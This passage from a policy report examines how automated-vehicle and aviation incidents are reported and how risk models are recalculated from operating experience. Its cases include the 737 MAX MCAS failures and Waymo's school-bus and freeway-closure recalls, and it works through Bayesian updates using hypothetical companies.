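| Maintenance problem or tampering | No | Yes |

If Corrie decides its software handled the cyclist correctly, it could conclude that it has nothing to remedy and skip the one-month report. The authorities would still have the first notification, and they can demand the supporting data.

The yearly report gives rates per hour or per kilometre, which American reports lack. But it combines data from all vehicles of one type, so it can hide a bad release, as Waymo's pooled crash rate could. The report must also "demonstrate" that the system performs as it did before launch, which encourages Corrie to write a defence of its car. The European Commission left these reporting duties unchanged when it amended the regulation in March 2026.

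### The argument over UN wording

UN Regulation No. 185 also lists reportable occurrences by type of report. The list includes failures to meet the driving requirements, performance problems that pose an unreasonable risk, and maintenance issues. During 2026, negotiators argued over the guidance explaining this list, and many of their proposals would soften it.

GlobalAutoRegs records a proposal to delete "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the driving requirements. The deletion is defensible, since a car waiting at a red light has not failed if someone drives into it. But without the example, Corrie could more easily treat the cyclist's injury as bad luck. GlobalAutoRegs also records a European Commission proposal to remove the word "expected" from an explanation of reportable occurrences, to avoid implying an obligation.

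A more important proposal, from July, would define a performance problem as one that presents an unreasonable risk or goes beyond expected variability. It would also delete the guidance's references to reduced safety margins and to exceeding overall limits on exposure to hazards (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs). Tern's close passes reduced the safety margin for months before the car clipped anyone. If the guidance no longer mentions safety margins, a company can more easily avoid reporting problems like this until someone gets hurt.

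A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would change the maintenance example from fitted hardware that falls short of its safety specification to failure to follow the manufacturer's repair instructions. The new example describes a fault by the garage, whereas the old one could also have described a fault by Corrie.

Under a July revision to the guidance on safe stops, a failure means that the car did not reach a safe state in the way its manufacturer documented in the safety case (GlobalAutoRegs). Cruise's car had a woman underneath it after a crash when it pulled over, as its designers intended. The collision would still be reportable, but the manoeuvre that did much of the harm might not count as a failure. The negotiators postponed the question of how to treat a badly chosen stopping place that contributes to another collision.

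GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a Commission proposal on this subject. According to the proposal, the UN rules on recorders in heavy vehicles, such as buses and trucks, set no representative change in speed for identifying a critical occurrence. Manufacturers could choose their own trigger but would not have to.

By the end of a July meeting in Brussels, negotiators had dealt with nearly 60 requests to change the guidance and accepted many, including some on reporting (GlobalAutoRegs). Companies should therefore work from the version WP.29 adopts rather than the drafts.

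Authorities also have to share information with each other. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal for automated lane keeping under which an authority would upload a manufacturer's critical-incident reports, in English, to a secure shared database within 14 days. An official in Italy could then learn of a crash in Finland while cars running the same software were still on Italian roads.

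### Crash counts without miles

Federal crash counts can make a safer company look worse because companies don't have to report their mileage. If Tern had 40 crashes in 10 million miles and a competitor had 10 in 1 million, Tern's count would be higher, but the competitor's crash rate would be two and a half times as high.

Adjusting for mileage would not be enough to make companies' crash counts comparable. A company whose cars transmit detailed data will learn of crashes that another company would miss, so good monitoring can make a safety record look worse. One crash can also appear several times, because each update and each company's report adds an entry. NHTSA supplies an identifier to match these entries, but it can be wrong if a company mistypes the vehicle identification number.

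Federal crash reports also leave out incidents that aren't crashes, such as a Tern car driving past a stopped school bus, blocking a fire engine or missing a cyclist by ten centimetres.

Reporting monthly mileage by city and software version would fix the largest of these problems and add little work, since operators already count their miles. NHTSA has required one operator, Cruise, to report how many vehicles it ran and how far they drove, under a 2024 settlement.

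### Who gets to read the reports

NHTSA publishes its crash data monthly, without the day of the crash or the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number. Companies can ask the agency to withhold three other fields: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), and the written account of the crash. The agency keeps these fields confidential until its chief counsel rules on the request.

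In 2025 Tesla withheld its accounts of robotaxi crashes from the public, while Waymo's were public. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. In its January 2026 survey, 89% of Americans said that companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators, though the question did not cover publication.

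Companies can argue that a full account exposes their technology, but this argument is weak for most crashes. "The car passed too close and clipped her handlebar" reveals nothing about Corrie's software. Companies can also argue that publicity makes lawyers water accounts down. This is a more serious worry, but confidentiality doesn't guarantee candour either, and the cyclist or a witness can point out what a published account omits. Researchers also need the accounts. Teoh and colleagues relied on them to decide which crashes were serious enough for police to hear about.

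Companies have even less justification for withholding whether the car was inside its ODD, because this shows whether they kept to their own limits. A fair compromise would be to publish a factual account and the ODD status, and keep sensor data and software details confidential.

Under the EU's reporting provisions, information goes to authorities, who are not required to publish it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, negotiators had settled their guidance on confidentiality and publication for R185 by spring 2026.

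### Learning without blame in aviation

Aviation has no exact equivalent of a car clipping a cyclist, so this example uses a near miss. Fulmar's camera outlines a taxiway instead of the runway, and Skua's pilot notices at 200 feet and abandons the landing. Nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged.

Under EU Regulation 376/2014, the pilot has 72 hours to report a significant safety risk of this kind. Skua then has 72 hours from learning of it to tell its authority. If Skua finds a safety risk, it must send preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and normally the final results within three months. This follow-up is more useful than the initial report because it requires the airline to explain the event.

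The FAA requires the holder of a type certificate to report certain failures and defects within 24 hours of determining that they occurred. The listed items are mostly physical faults, such as fires, brake failures and flight-control malfunctions. It is debatable whether the list covers a working camera that outlines the wrong strip of tarmac, and Fulmar should settle this with the FAA beforehand. For small drones under Part 107, the pilot has ten days to report a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone.

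Voluntary reports cover incidents that mandatory reporting misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and mechanics, and it removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally cannot use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it from another source.

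The EU calls this approach "just culture". Staff are not punished for honest mistakes that are reasonable given their training and experience, but they can be punished for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. If a Skua mechanic forgets to clean the camera lens and says so, the airline should fix the checklist. If the mechanic signs for an inspection that never happened, Skua can dismiss them.

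Aviation keeps learning from incidents separate from assigning blame because the people who make mistakes often know the most about them. A flight recorder can show that a pilot descended late, but not that two similar airport names confused the pilot. A pilot who expects to lose their licence may not report the confusion, and others may not learn of it until another crew makes the same error.

#### Would it work for robotaxis?

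Protecting pilots from punishment encourages them to report incidents, and the same protection should help with Tern's remote staff and Corrie's engineers, who have the same reasons for silence. It has no effect on software, though, and most of the evidence about the software's driving belongs to the company. Giving Corrie immunity in return for a crash report would mean excusing a possible defect to obtain information that the law already requires. Mandatory reports should stay enforceable, with penalties for companies that mislead regulators, as in aviation. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about the 737 MAX.

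Sharing incident reports between competitors is harder. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but if only two companies run robotaxis in a city, removing the name from a report does little to hide which company filed it. A small company might also worry that a larger rival would learn more from the exchange than it shared. But Cruise's crash hurt public trust in the whole industry, so its competitors had an interest in preventing it.

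Carmakers already pool some data. Since 2018, several have shared data on driver-assistance features through a partnership with NHTSA. MITRE, an independent non-profit, holds the data and publishes combined results. In September 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles set up a task force on exchanging information about driving scenarios, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Corrie could contribute the speeds, lighting and road layout from the cyclist's crash, along with the gap its car measured and the actual gap, without naming the city or the date. Another company could then simulate the same pass before one of its cars encountered it on the road.

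## Recalculating risk from operating experience

Corrie estimated that people stepping out from behind buses would suffer 0.02 serious injuries a year. It multiplied 1,000 encounters a year by a 1/5,000 chance of a crash and a 1/10 chance that a crash causes serious injury. The number of encounters was a forecast, the chance of a crash came from simulation, and the chance of serious injury was an assumption. After a year in service, Corrie can count the encounters and has some evidence about crashes, but still almost none about how severe the injuries are. Recalibration means updating the model with this evidence and checking whether the new estimate still meets the threshold.

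### What the model contains and when to reopen it

A risk model contains event rates, exposure, severity, and assumptions about people and surroundings. The assumptions are the easiest to overlook because many, such as Corrie's belief that pedestrians rarely turn back, have no number. For each entry, Corrie should record the value, its source, and what observation would change it.

| Reason to reopen the model | What to recalculate first |
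|---|---|
| Scheduled review, at least once a year | Every rate and exposure figure, including those that look fine |
| An SPI crosses its limit | The claim behind that SPI, then other hazards with the same cause |
| An event nobody expected | The hazard list, before any of the numbers |
| A new city | Exposure, and assumptions about local road users |
| New software | Crash probabilities, and how much the old evidence still counts |

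The scheduled review catches slow changes, such as a gradual rise in the number of electric scooters, which may never set off an alert.

### A worked Bayesian update

Suppose Corrie's cars now run in five cities and drive 50 million miles in a year. The model predicted two serious pedestrian injuries per 100 million miles, but three occurred, a rate of six per 100 million. Three is a small number, and even if the true rate were two per 100 million, three or more injuries would occur in about 8% of such years. Corrie has reason to raise its estimate, but not to discard the model.

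A Bayesian update combines the earlier estimate, called the prior, with the new data. Corrie first decides how many miles of experience its prior is worth. If it chooses 100 million, the prior counts as two injuries in 100 million miles, and Corrie adds the new record to it:

(2 + 3) / (100 million + 50 million) = 3.3 per 100 million miles

In mathematical terms, the prior is a gamma distribution, the injury count follows a Poisson distribution, and the result is another gamma distribution. Its 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 6.8, so the true rate could still be below two. The weight of the prior makes a large difference:

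| Weight of the prior | Injuries it counts as | Updated rate per 100 million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million miles | 0.4 | 4.9 | 1.1–11 |
| 100 million miles | 2 | 3.3 | 1.1–6.8 |
| 500 million miles | 10 | 2.4 | 1.3–3.8 |

If the threshold were three per 100 million miles, Corrie's best estimate would meet it only with the heaviest prior, so an auditor should ask what justifies that weight. A weight of 500 million miles implies that the prediction is typically within about a third of the true rate. If Corrie's predictions for its first cities were off by a factor of two, it can't justify giving the prior that much weight.

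### Discounting old miles after a software change

Corrie now has the equivalent of five injuries in 150 million miles, and it releases new pedestrian software. One way to carry over the old evidence is to use a power prior, which multiplies both the injuries and the miles by a factor between zero and one. With a factor of 0.3, the old record counts as 1.5 injuries in 45 million miles. The estimate is still 3.3 injuries per 100 million miles, but new data will change it more.

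Here are two possible results from the new version's first 20 million miles, with rates per 100 million miles:

| Factor applied to the old record | Estimate after no injuries | Estimate after three injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

A heavy discount exposes a bad release sooner, but it can also lower the risk estimate too far when a release has merely been lucky. By the rule of three, 20 million clean miles rule out only rates above 15 per 100 million miles, yet with a factor of 0.1 they cut the estimate by more than half. A company that chose the factor after seeing the results could discount heavily when they were good and lightly when they were bad. Corrie should therefore write the factor into the release file before the first car gets the update.

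The discount factor can differ by hazard. For a rewrite of pedestrian prediction, Corrie might use 0.1 for pedestrian injuries and 0.9 for cars that hit it from behind. Discounting doesn't change the starting estimate, so engineers who suspect the new version is worse also have to raise that estimate.

Old evidence also becomes less relevant when the software stays the same, because streets change. If Corrie drives 50 million miles a year and halves the weight of past miles every year, the weighted total approaches 100 million (50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on). The estimate then stays responsive to recent changes, but the limit on the total keeps it from becoming very precise.

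### A wrong number or a wrong model

This arithmetic depends on the model having the right structure. Suppose all three injuries happened outside schools at the end of the day, on streets that make up 0.2% of the fleet's miles, or 100,000 miles. The average of 3.3 injuries per 100 million miles would then be wrong for both those streets and the rest, and Corrie would need to split the model in two, with a separate rate for each group.

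A risk model can be wrong even when all its inputs are correct, if it treats related factors as independent. Suppose it rains 10% of the time, and in rain five times as many people run out from behind buses and each is five times as likely to be hit. Averaged over all weather, both figures are 1.4 times their dry value, so a model that multiplies the averages puts the risk at 1.96 times its dry value. The true risk is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4 times the dry value, so the model underestimates it by 42%.

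The worst case is a hazard that isn't in the model, like Tern's passengers opening doors into cyclists. The model gives that event a probability of zero, and because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, it stays at zero however many cyclists are injured. Before adding an event to the count, someone at Corrie should read the account and check whether the model includes that way for it to happen.

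### A thousand feet between aircraft

Aviation has recalculated the risk of collision between vertically separated airliners every year for decades. Airliners at cruising height used to fly at least 2,000 feet apart vertically. The reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM), introduced over the North Atlantic in 1997, cut this to 1,000 feet at heights between 29,000 and 41,000 feet. This let more aircraft fly at fuel-efficient heights but left less margin for error.

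Regional monitoring agencies estimate collision risk in two parts. Technical risk comes from altimeters and other equipment, and operational risk comes mainly from mistakes by pilots and controllers. The *RVSM Safety Monitoring Report (SMR) 2025* (2026), from the Middle East's agency, MIDRMA, gives ICAO's targets as at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour for technical risk and 5 × 10⁻⁹ overall, or one fatal accident in 200 million hours.

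#### How the collision model works

The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026) explains the calculation. The model treats each aircraft as a box, and two aircraft collide if their boxes overlap in length, width and height at the same moment. With the symbols simplified, the number of collisions per flight hour is:

E × (L/D) × P₁ × P₂ × (u/2L + v/2W + w/2H)

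E is the average number of other aircraft within a distance D, such as 120 nautical miles. L, W and H are the aircraft's length, wingspan and height. P₁ is the chance that two aircraft overlap sideways, and P₂ is the chance that they overlap vertically even though they should be 1,000 feet apart. The bracket contains their relative speeds along the track, across it and vertically, and converts time spent overlapping into a number of collisions.

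In this example, E = 1, P₁ = 0.1 and P₂ = 10⁻⁸, and the boxes are 0.03 nautical miles long and wide and 0.01 high. If one aircraft slowly overtakes another (u = 20 knots, v = 4, w = 1), the result is 0.11 × 10⁻⁹. If they fly towards each other at a combined 960 knots, it is 4.0 × 10⁻⁹, about 36 times as high. An agency therefore has to know which routes carry traffic both ways.

Better navigation makes P₁ worse because satellite guidance keeps aircraft so close to the centre of a route that one at the wrong height is directly in another's path. Pilots over the ocean therefore choose at random between the centreline and one or two miles to the right. If everyone did so evenly, two aircraft going the same way would line up a third of the time, and two going opposite ways a ninth of the time. ICAO's *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2025) found that the four best operators came close to an even split,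 but another flew one mile right 99.9% of the time, so its aircraft nearly always line up with each other when they go the same way.

To estimate operational risk, agencies collect reports of "large height deviations", in which an aircraft is at least 300 feet from its expected level. A group with expertise in air traffic control and mathematics reviews each report and assigns it a number of minutes spent at the wrong level or a number of levels crossed. The model has a risk value for each minute and each level, with separate values for same-direction and opposite-direction traffic (the Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency).

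#### Checking the altimeters

A drifting altimeter is hard to notice from the cockpit. The pilot flies at the height it shows, and the transponder sends the same wrong height to the controller, so the aircraft appears to both to be at the correct height. Detecting the error requires a measurement independent of the altimeter. Ground stations can measure an aircraft's height as it passes over, a technician can carry a GPS unit aboard, or an agency can compare the pressure height and satellite height that the aircraft broadcasts, correcting for the weather.

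*Balancing Aircraft HKP vs The Risk of Collision in RVSM Airspace* (Manala, 2026) gives the interval between height-keeping checks as 1,000 flight hours or 24 months. Broadcast data allow more frequent checks during ordinary flights. MIDRMA has proposed accepting an aircraft after five valid measurements within 90 days.

Through these checks, American monitors identified 278 aircraft with large altimeter errors between 2016 and 2026, and a growing share of them were private and business aircraft, according to ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting of the Regional Airspace Safety Monitoring Advisory* (2026).

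#### Recent results

Most of the latest regional estimates are below the overall target of 5:

| Airspace | Year | Total vertical risk (× 10⁻⁹ per flight hour) |
|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic | 2025 | **22.0** |
| Pacific | 2025 | **8.05** |
| Japan | 2025 | 3.21 |
| Australia and neighbours | 2025 | 2.2 |
| Indonesia | 2025 | 2.17 |
| Southeast Asia | 2025 | 1.82 |
| Caribbean and South America | 2024 | 1.26 |
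| South Asia and Indian Ocean | 2025 | 1.14 |
| Middle East | 2025 | 0.93 |
| China | 2025 | 0.92 |

A regional average can hide areas where risk is over the target. In the Caribbean and South America, there were five such areas: La Paz, Panama, Curaçao, Port-au-Prince and Santo Domingo (ICAO).

The North Atlantic estimate has been over the target for at least three years, at 20.3 in 2023 and 33.1 in 2024 (ICAO's *North Atlantic Annual Safety Report* (2024)). At the 2025 rate and traffic, the model predicts a fatal accident about every 19 years, compared with every 83 years at the target. Two long events made up 44% of the 2025 estimate, but without them it would still have been 12.4. The region's revised model, due to apply from the 2026 results, will reduce the influence of such events (ICAO), although an aircraft at the wrong height is exposed to risk for as long as it stays there.

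Low figures may also be unreliable. Indonesia reported 23 height deviations per 100,000 flight hours in 2025, while Southeast Asia reported only 1.1. Controllers in Southeast Asia may make far fewer mistakes or report far fewer of them. The agency that covers the region has raised the possibility of under-reporting because Hanoi, Phnom Penh and Vientiane, among others, have sent it several reports of no deviations over the past three years. It received no deviation reports from Myanmar for 2025 and has received no data from Afghanistan since August 2021 (ICAO). MIDRMA also warns that missing reports reduce confidence in its result.

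Africa has a more basic problem with collecting data. Its risk estimate for 2018 was 75.4, about 15 times the target (ICAO). *AFI RVSM Collision Risk Assessment Data* (2025), by the continent's monitoring agency, ARMA, reported that officials were still not answering the agency's requests for data and that its list of national contacts was out of date.

Good data lead to specific repairs. Most deviations in Asia happen when one control centre hands an aircraft to the next with the wrong height or no message. *Elevated Risk of Mid Air Collision at Airspace Boundaries in RVSM Airspace* (2025), a notice from Malaysia's regulator, CAAM, called on airlines and control services to find the causes in their own operations. Between California and Hawaii, controllers introduced several measures, including a tool that shows conflicts caused by a wrong handover, and the estimated risk fell from 15.1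 to 6.4 in a year. After an aircraft in the Pacific spent 64 minutes in one such deviation, the control service changed its software (ICAO).

Interference with satellite navigation could now require a change to the risk model itself. Jamming can affect many aircraft at once and also corrupts the satellite-derived heights that monitoring agencies use to check altimeters. The agencies have created a separate reporting category for interference but have not decided how to count it.

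### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions, so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. It relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface of the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again seconds after the pilots countered it.

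Boeing reviewed the change but did not redo the full safety assessment, and important FAA certification staff did not know about it. The hazard rating depended on pilots recognising a false activation and responding within about four seconds. In a Boeing simulator in 2012, a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic, according to the House transportation committee's 2020 final report. Boeing therefore already had evidence that the four-second assumption was wrong. The analysis was also wrong to consider the false activation alone, because in service a failed sensor also set off several other warnings.

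#### The FAA's estimate

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a sensor failed, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for the fault, and Boeing began work on new software.

In December the FAA ran its standard fleet-risk calculation, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). In outline, it multiplies the hours the fleet will fly by the chance of the fault per hour and the chance that the fault causes a fatal accident. Analysts run it for the fleet's whole life and for the period until a fix is ready. The FAA estimated that if nobody fixed MCAS, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its life. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, disclosed the estimate at a hearing a year later and said it assumed that 99 crews in 100 would follow the new procedure and respond correctly within ten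 seconds.

The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and a rough calculation shows how that could look reasonable. If the estimate was for 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, it implied one crash every two years for the full fleet. Only about 350 had entered service, so the chance of a crash over eight months would be about 2%.

That figure depends directly on the 1% of crews expected to fail. Two crews had already faced the fault in the Lion Air aircraft. One had recovered the day before the crash, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, and the other had not. The same update that Corrie used for injuries works here:

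| Weight of the 1-in-100 assumption | Updated chance that a crew fails | Chance of a crash in eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Not updated | 1% | 2% |
| 100 crews | 2% | 5% |
| 10 crews | 9% | 20% |

The FAA could fairly have answered that neither crew had seen the new procedure. But it had no measurement of how crews who had seen it would perform. Testing a few dozen ordinary airline pilots in a simulator would have provided one within weeks.

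On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same kind of false activation, killing all 157 people aboard. The crew had cut power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but at that speed they could not move it back by hand. China grounded the model the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

#### What the law changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 bars the FAA from delegating approval of a critical design feature on an airliner until the agency has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. The Act also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without direct pilot input, and about significant changes to those systems. The National Academies reviewed the fleet-risk method in 2022 and recommended better treatment of uncertainty and human error.

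### Why separation monitoring worked better

The height checks come from equipment that the airline does not control, and controllers report many of the deviations. For MCAS, the company seeking approval supplied the critical number, and its contrary evidence stayed inside the company. Independent data would probably have made the greatest difference.

Monitoring agencies also have limits that they agreed on before seeing the results. In Southeast Asia, a boundary counted as a "hot spot" in 2025 if it had nine deviations or an operational risk of at least 0.066 × 10⁻⁹. It normally stays on the hot spot list until the countries involved have finished their repairs, even if the count falls (ICAO). The FAA had guidelines for acceptable fleet risk, but a limit offers little protection when the risk estimate compared with it is based on an untested guess.

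Authority to act explains less than one might expect about whether an organization responds to a recalculated risk. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX in December 2018 but chose not to. The monitoring agencies can't ground anything, which is a weakness; they report to countries and control services, which decide what to do. ICAO writes that the North Atlantic meets or exceeds global expectations of safety "even if the [target level of safety] and other targets are not fully met". If a region can miss its target by a factor of four and still be described that way, the target is more an aspiration than a limit that triggers action.

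Separation is also the easier problem because agencies have hundreds of recorded deviations a year to learn from, whereas the FAA had two flights. Corrie will have many close passes and hard-braking events to learn from, but few if any examples of its rarest failures. For those failures, it should decide before launch which single event would be enough to stop the service while it rechecks the model.

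### Continuous assessment for automated driving

Road researchers are trying to make this kind of recalculation routine. CERTAIN, the EU project on in-service monitoring, runs from 2025 to 2028. According to Op den Camp and de Gelder, it aims for a method that covers a system's whole life, including over-the-air updates. The method should give an early indication when a car in daily use responds differently from what was expected of the approved system. For Corrie, this would mean keeping the predictions from the approval tests and comparing them with how the cars behave on the street. If cars slowed to 15 mph beside a stopped bus in the simulator but the fleet passes at 22 mph, something is wrong even if nobody has been hurt.

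The comparison needs up-to-date exposure figures, which a second EU project, SYNERGIES, could help to provide. It is linking databases of traffic scenarios from different countries so users can search them as one. It is also developing measures of how well a set of scenarios covers a given ODD, and tools that record each search so someone can reconstruct it later (Op den Camp and de Gelder). If Tern moves from Lyon to Turin, Corrie could use local data to replace its French estimate of how often people step out from behind buses. The project will help only if companies and countries keep adding data, and rare scenarios will remain the hardest to count.

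Engineers have to update the safety case when they recalculate the risk. Chen and colleagues, one of whom is an engineer from the self-driving company Wayve, point out that maintaining it by hand is slow and introduces inconsistencies when a system changes quickly. They also criticise two earlier machine-learning frameworks for concentrating on the period before launch. Their own template has a separate branch of the safety case for the period after deployment. It prompts engineers to consider six possible sources of trouble in each phase: people, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. Engineers fill in spreadsheets, and software is meant to redraw the argument from them.

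With such links in place, the software could flag every claim that depends on an estimate when that estimate changes. When Tern's cars recorded more pedestrians turning back than Corrie had assumed, the claim about buses would lose its support that day, and so would the track tests and simulations that shared the assumption. People would still have to decide whether the cars should keep running in the meantime. CERTAIN has until 2028 to deliver its method, so companies launching before then will have to build their own.

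## Restricting, recalling and repairing a system in service

Once Corrie learns that a claim in its safety case is false, someone has to decide whether Tern's cars go out the next morning. Stopping the whole fleet is only one option.

| Response | Who can order it | Evidence that normally justifies it | Cost if it proves unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | The company | An alert that chance could explain | Staff time |
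| Narrow the ODD | The company, or an authority that sets conditions on its permit or approval | Failures that cluster on certain streets or in certain weather | Lost trips there |
| Change the software | The company, with the authority's consent if the approval covers the change | A fault that engineers can reproduce | Possible new faults |
| Recall | The manufacturer, or NHTSA by order | A defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk | Low for software, high for parts |
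| Suspend the service | The company, or the authority that issued its permit or approval | Severe or repeated failures, or a company that misled the authority | Every trip |
| Ground an aircraft type | An aviation authority | An unsafe condition that other aircraft of the type probably share | Cancelled flights |

Narrowing the ODD is often the quickest way to reduce the risk, because it can work before engineers understand the fault. In a 2026 recall over flooded roads, NHTSA recorded that Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April while still developing a permanent remedy.

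In American law, a recall is a formal notice that a vehicle has a safety defect, with a duty to fix it free of charge. The car may stay on the road throughout. NHTSA can order a recall, but it must first prove its case and hear the company's objections, so manufacturers start nearly all recalls themselves, often during an investigation. Members of the public can also petition for a recall. In September 2026 a petitioner sent the agency three links to video of Tesla robotaxis allegedly speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency opened a review on 9 October, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

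### Acting too early or too late

Suppose Corrie suspects that a new release is dangerous. The cars normally have 0.04 serious-injury crashes per million miles, but with a faulty release they would have 0.40. If Tern stops the service, its passengers will travel with human drivers, who have 0.21 per million miles. Tern's cars drive nearly half their miles empty, so human drivers would need only about half a million miles to replace a million of Tern's, and would have about 0.105 serious-injury crashes over that distance.

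Suspending the service therefore reduces expected harm only if the chance that the release is faulty is above 18% (0.04 + 0.36 × 0.18 = 0.105). Going back to the previous version keeps the rate at 0.04, so it makes sense even if the chance of a fault is 2%. Tern should always have an earlier version ready to reinstall.

The weak point is the 18%, which is a guess because nobody knows on the first day how likely the fault is. The FAA relied on a similar guess when it let the 737 MAX keep flying. The limits Corrie set before launch avoid some of the argument, provided they also specify who can order each response at any hour.

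### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down the other side, passing close to students who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency knew of only one incident, but it judged it likely that similar ones had already happened, based on its contact with Waymo and the roughly two million miles the company's cars were driving each week (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)).

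In a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the fault to the interaction of an old feature with a new software release. The feature had long kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release, dated 20 August, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the lights were still flashing.

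| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | The new release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring picks up what proves to be the first known case |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves an urgent update |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the update in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
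| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo had already updated every affected car when it filed the recall. The recall still mattered because it put the defect and the claimed remedy on the public record, and NHTSA can investigate a remedy that fails.

Waymo's monitoring found the problem, but its vehicles drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known case and the last update. The filing lists 12 police citations and no collisions, and mentions no restriction on driving near schools during that time.

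Texas authorities asked for such a restriction, but Waymo declined to suspend service in school districts because it believed its software fixes were sufficient (Axios (2025), *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). It told Reuters that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson (2025), *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). A week later, The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin school officials had pointed to at least three more incidents since the update. Pausing near schools at pick-up times would have reduced Waymo's trips only slightly, and Waymo could have used the pause to check the update.

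#### What the update did not cover

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading students. The car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account, from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is preliminary.

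The auditor of Corrie's school-bus claim raised the same doubt, that a remote worker might wrongly tell the car it could go. Waymo had repaired one cause of the violations, but this violation had a different one. A remedy should restore the whole claim that the car waits for school buses, so Waymo needed to check every way that claim could fail.

Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo's Safety Board also looked at how often people do this before it decided on the recall. Comparing the cars with human drivers helps judge how much danger the cars add, but it is no defence under a standard of competent and careful driving.

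#### The query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether the remedy had worked (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Austin's school district alone documented 19 incidents during the 2025 school year.

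These figures show that the problem continued, but not that the update was useless. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. Roughly 36 school weeks then passed before the query. At a constant weekly rate, 80% of violations would fall in the second period. Even if the update had prevented 70% of those later violations, there would still be more after it (0.3 × 36 = 10.8 weeks' worth) than before it (nine weeks' worth). To measure the improvement, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met in each period.

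### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's second case also involves a remedy that did not hold, but here the company restricted its cars sooner.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned work zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again and recalls 3,871 vehicles in June |
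| 5 November | Three cars enter an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame | California bars Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stops freeway service elsewhere |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the April and May events. Waymo attributed them to cars either failing to recognise the work zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The software remedy improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they detected a possible work zone. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

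Nineteen weeks later, the cars were in closed lanes again. On 6 November, the day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

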